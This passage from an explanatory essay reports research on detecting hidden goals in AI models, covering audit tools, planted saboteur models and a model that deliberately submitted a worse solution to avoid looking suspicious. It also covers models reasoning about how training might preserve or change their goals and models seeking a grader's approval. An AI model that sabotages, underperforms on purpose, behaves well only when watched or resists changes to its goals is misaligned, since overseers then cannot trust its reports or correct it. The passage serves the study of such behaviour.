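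Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behavior into the model. The best tool worked in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It did little better than ordinary conversation on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of concealment training. Nobody knows which of these models best resembles one that develops an unwanted goal by itself.

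The researchers tried to make models more honest by adding a pattern to their internal activity, calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. The models then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. People usually trust a confession because the speaker has no apparent motive to make a false one, but that reasoning is unsafe with a model that will confess because someone has adjusted its internal activity.

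The *AuditBench* investigator also knew that every model was hiding something, so it could not falsely accuse an innocent one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included innocent models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, mixed them with two harmless versions, and gave an auditor two hours to identify the saboteurs. The auditor, who worked with an automated testing agent, classified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur, because the evidence against the other two was lost among thousands of conversations. The auditor found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations.

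These saboteurs were easier to catch because they had not been trained to hide from an audit. Even so, one of them behaved well for a bad reason. When an employee without the authority to give such an order told it to release another AI model outside the company, it refused, which would have looked like loyalty to anyone who saw only the refusal. In its reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered that the order might be a test, in which case refusing would earn it trust and more freedom to do damage later.

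### Reasoning in view and the motive still unclear

That saboteur's written reasoning revealed the sabotage, and other models have also stated a motive plainly. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." Some people who underreport their winnings apparently also worry about looking suspicious.

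Reasoning about training is harder to interpret. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe noticing such reasoning while reading transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. The model occasionally considered how its actions might change future models, although nothing in the tests mentioned training. For example, it might reason that a harmful action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning.

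GLM-5.3 appeared to think that it was protecting goals its developers wanted it to have. But at least three motives would fit the same words:

- It aims to do what its developers want, now and in future versions.
- It aims to keep its present goals, whatever they are, and believes that its developers share them.
- It expects a grader to reward conscientious reasoning.

Each of these motives would lead the model to avoid the harmful action. If the developers changed their minds, a model with the first motive would accept new goals, while one with the second might resist them. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of reward-seeking. This would explain where the reasoning came from, but the model could now have any of the three motives.

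A version of Højmark and colleagues' experiment might help. Researchers could teach copies of GLM-5.3 that its developers now want something different, then see whether the copies protect the old goals or adopt the new ones.

OpenAI describes similar reasoning in one of its internal models, which led to quite different actions. Sometimes the model avoided behavior that training might reinforce, and sometimes it considered this possibility and went ahead anyway. It also asked for some of its outputs to be left out of training or given a negative reward. An observer who knew only that the model was thinking about its training could not have predicted which of these it would do.

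A salesman knows he is selling a car, but a model's view of its own situation can be unclear. In its work on "metagaming", its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario, OpenAI notes that models may use "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, or switch between beliefs about which one they are in.

Written reasoning is also incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to please it in 39% to 42%. So in at least some transcripts, they acted to please the grader without mentioning it.

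### Whether models have motives at all

A motive this hard to identify may not exist. On this view, training strengthens whatever habits scored well, and people then invent purposes for them. An example from Højmark and colleagues supports this. A model could learn to mark difficult programming tests as "skip" just because doing so raised its score, without ever representing a grader or a reward. Someone who called this a desire to cheat might wrongly expect the model to cheat in other ways or hide what it had done.

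The opposing view is that a goal is worth attributing to a model if it predicts what the model will do. A developer who wants to know whether an agent will keep a promise does not need to settle whether the agent feels any desire to break it. Saying what the agent is trying to achieve is then a short way of describing how it would behave in many situations, including untested ones.

A fixed habit should stay the same if the model learns something new about its grader, whereas a goal should produce whatever behavior now serves it. The late version of o3 showed a difference of 78 points, which clearly fits a goal. The early version showed a difference of only 16 points, so habit is a more plausible explanation for it than for the late version.

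A goal should also affect behavior in cases that training left out. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues withheld five of the reward-model biases from the later stages of training. A model that had learned by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers went on to exploit these five too, while a model that had only imitated high-scoring answers generalized much less well. Describing the first model as trying to please reward models therefore predicts behavior that a list of its trained habits would miss, but the same description would be misleading for the second model.

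Tests like these therefore support attributing goals to some models. They give much less support to a user who guesses a model's motive from a conversation, as one would with a person. The results also apply to particular kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in programming but not in ordinary chat, whereas a salesman wants money whichever customer he is talking to.

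Their test also doesn't show why a model seeks a grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid being changed so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both kinds of model would behave alike whenever they thought a grader was present. Researchers could tell them apart only by observing them when they were convinced that nobody was checking, which would not be possible if the models suspected a test.
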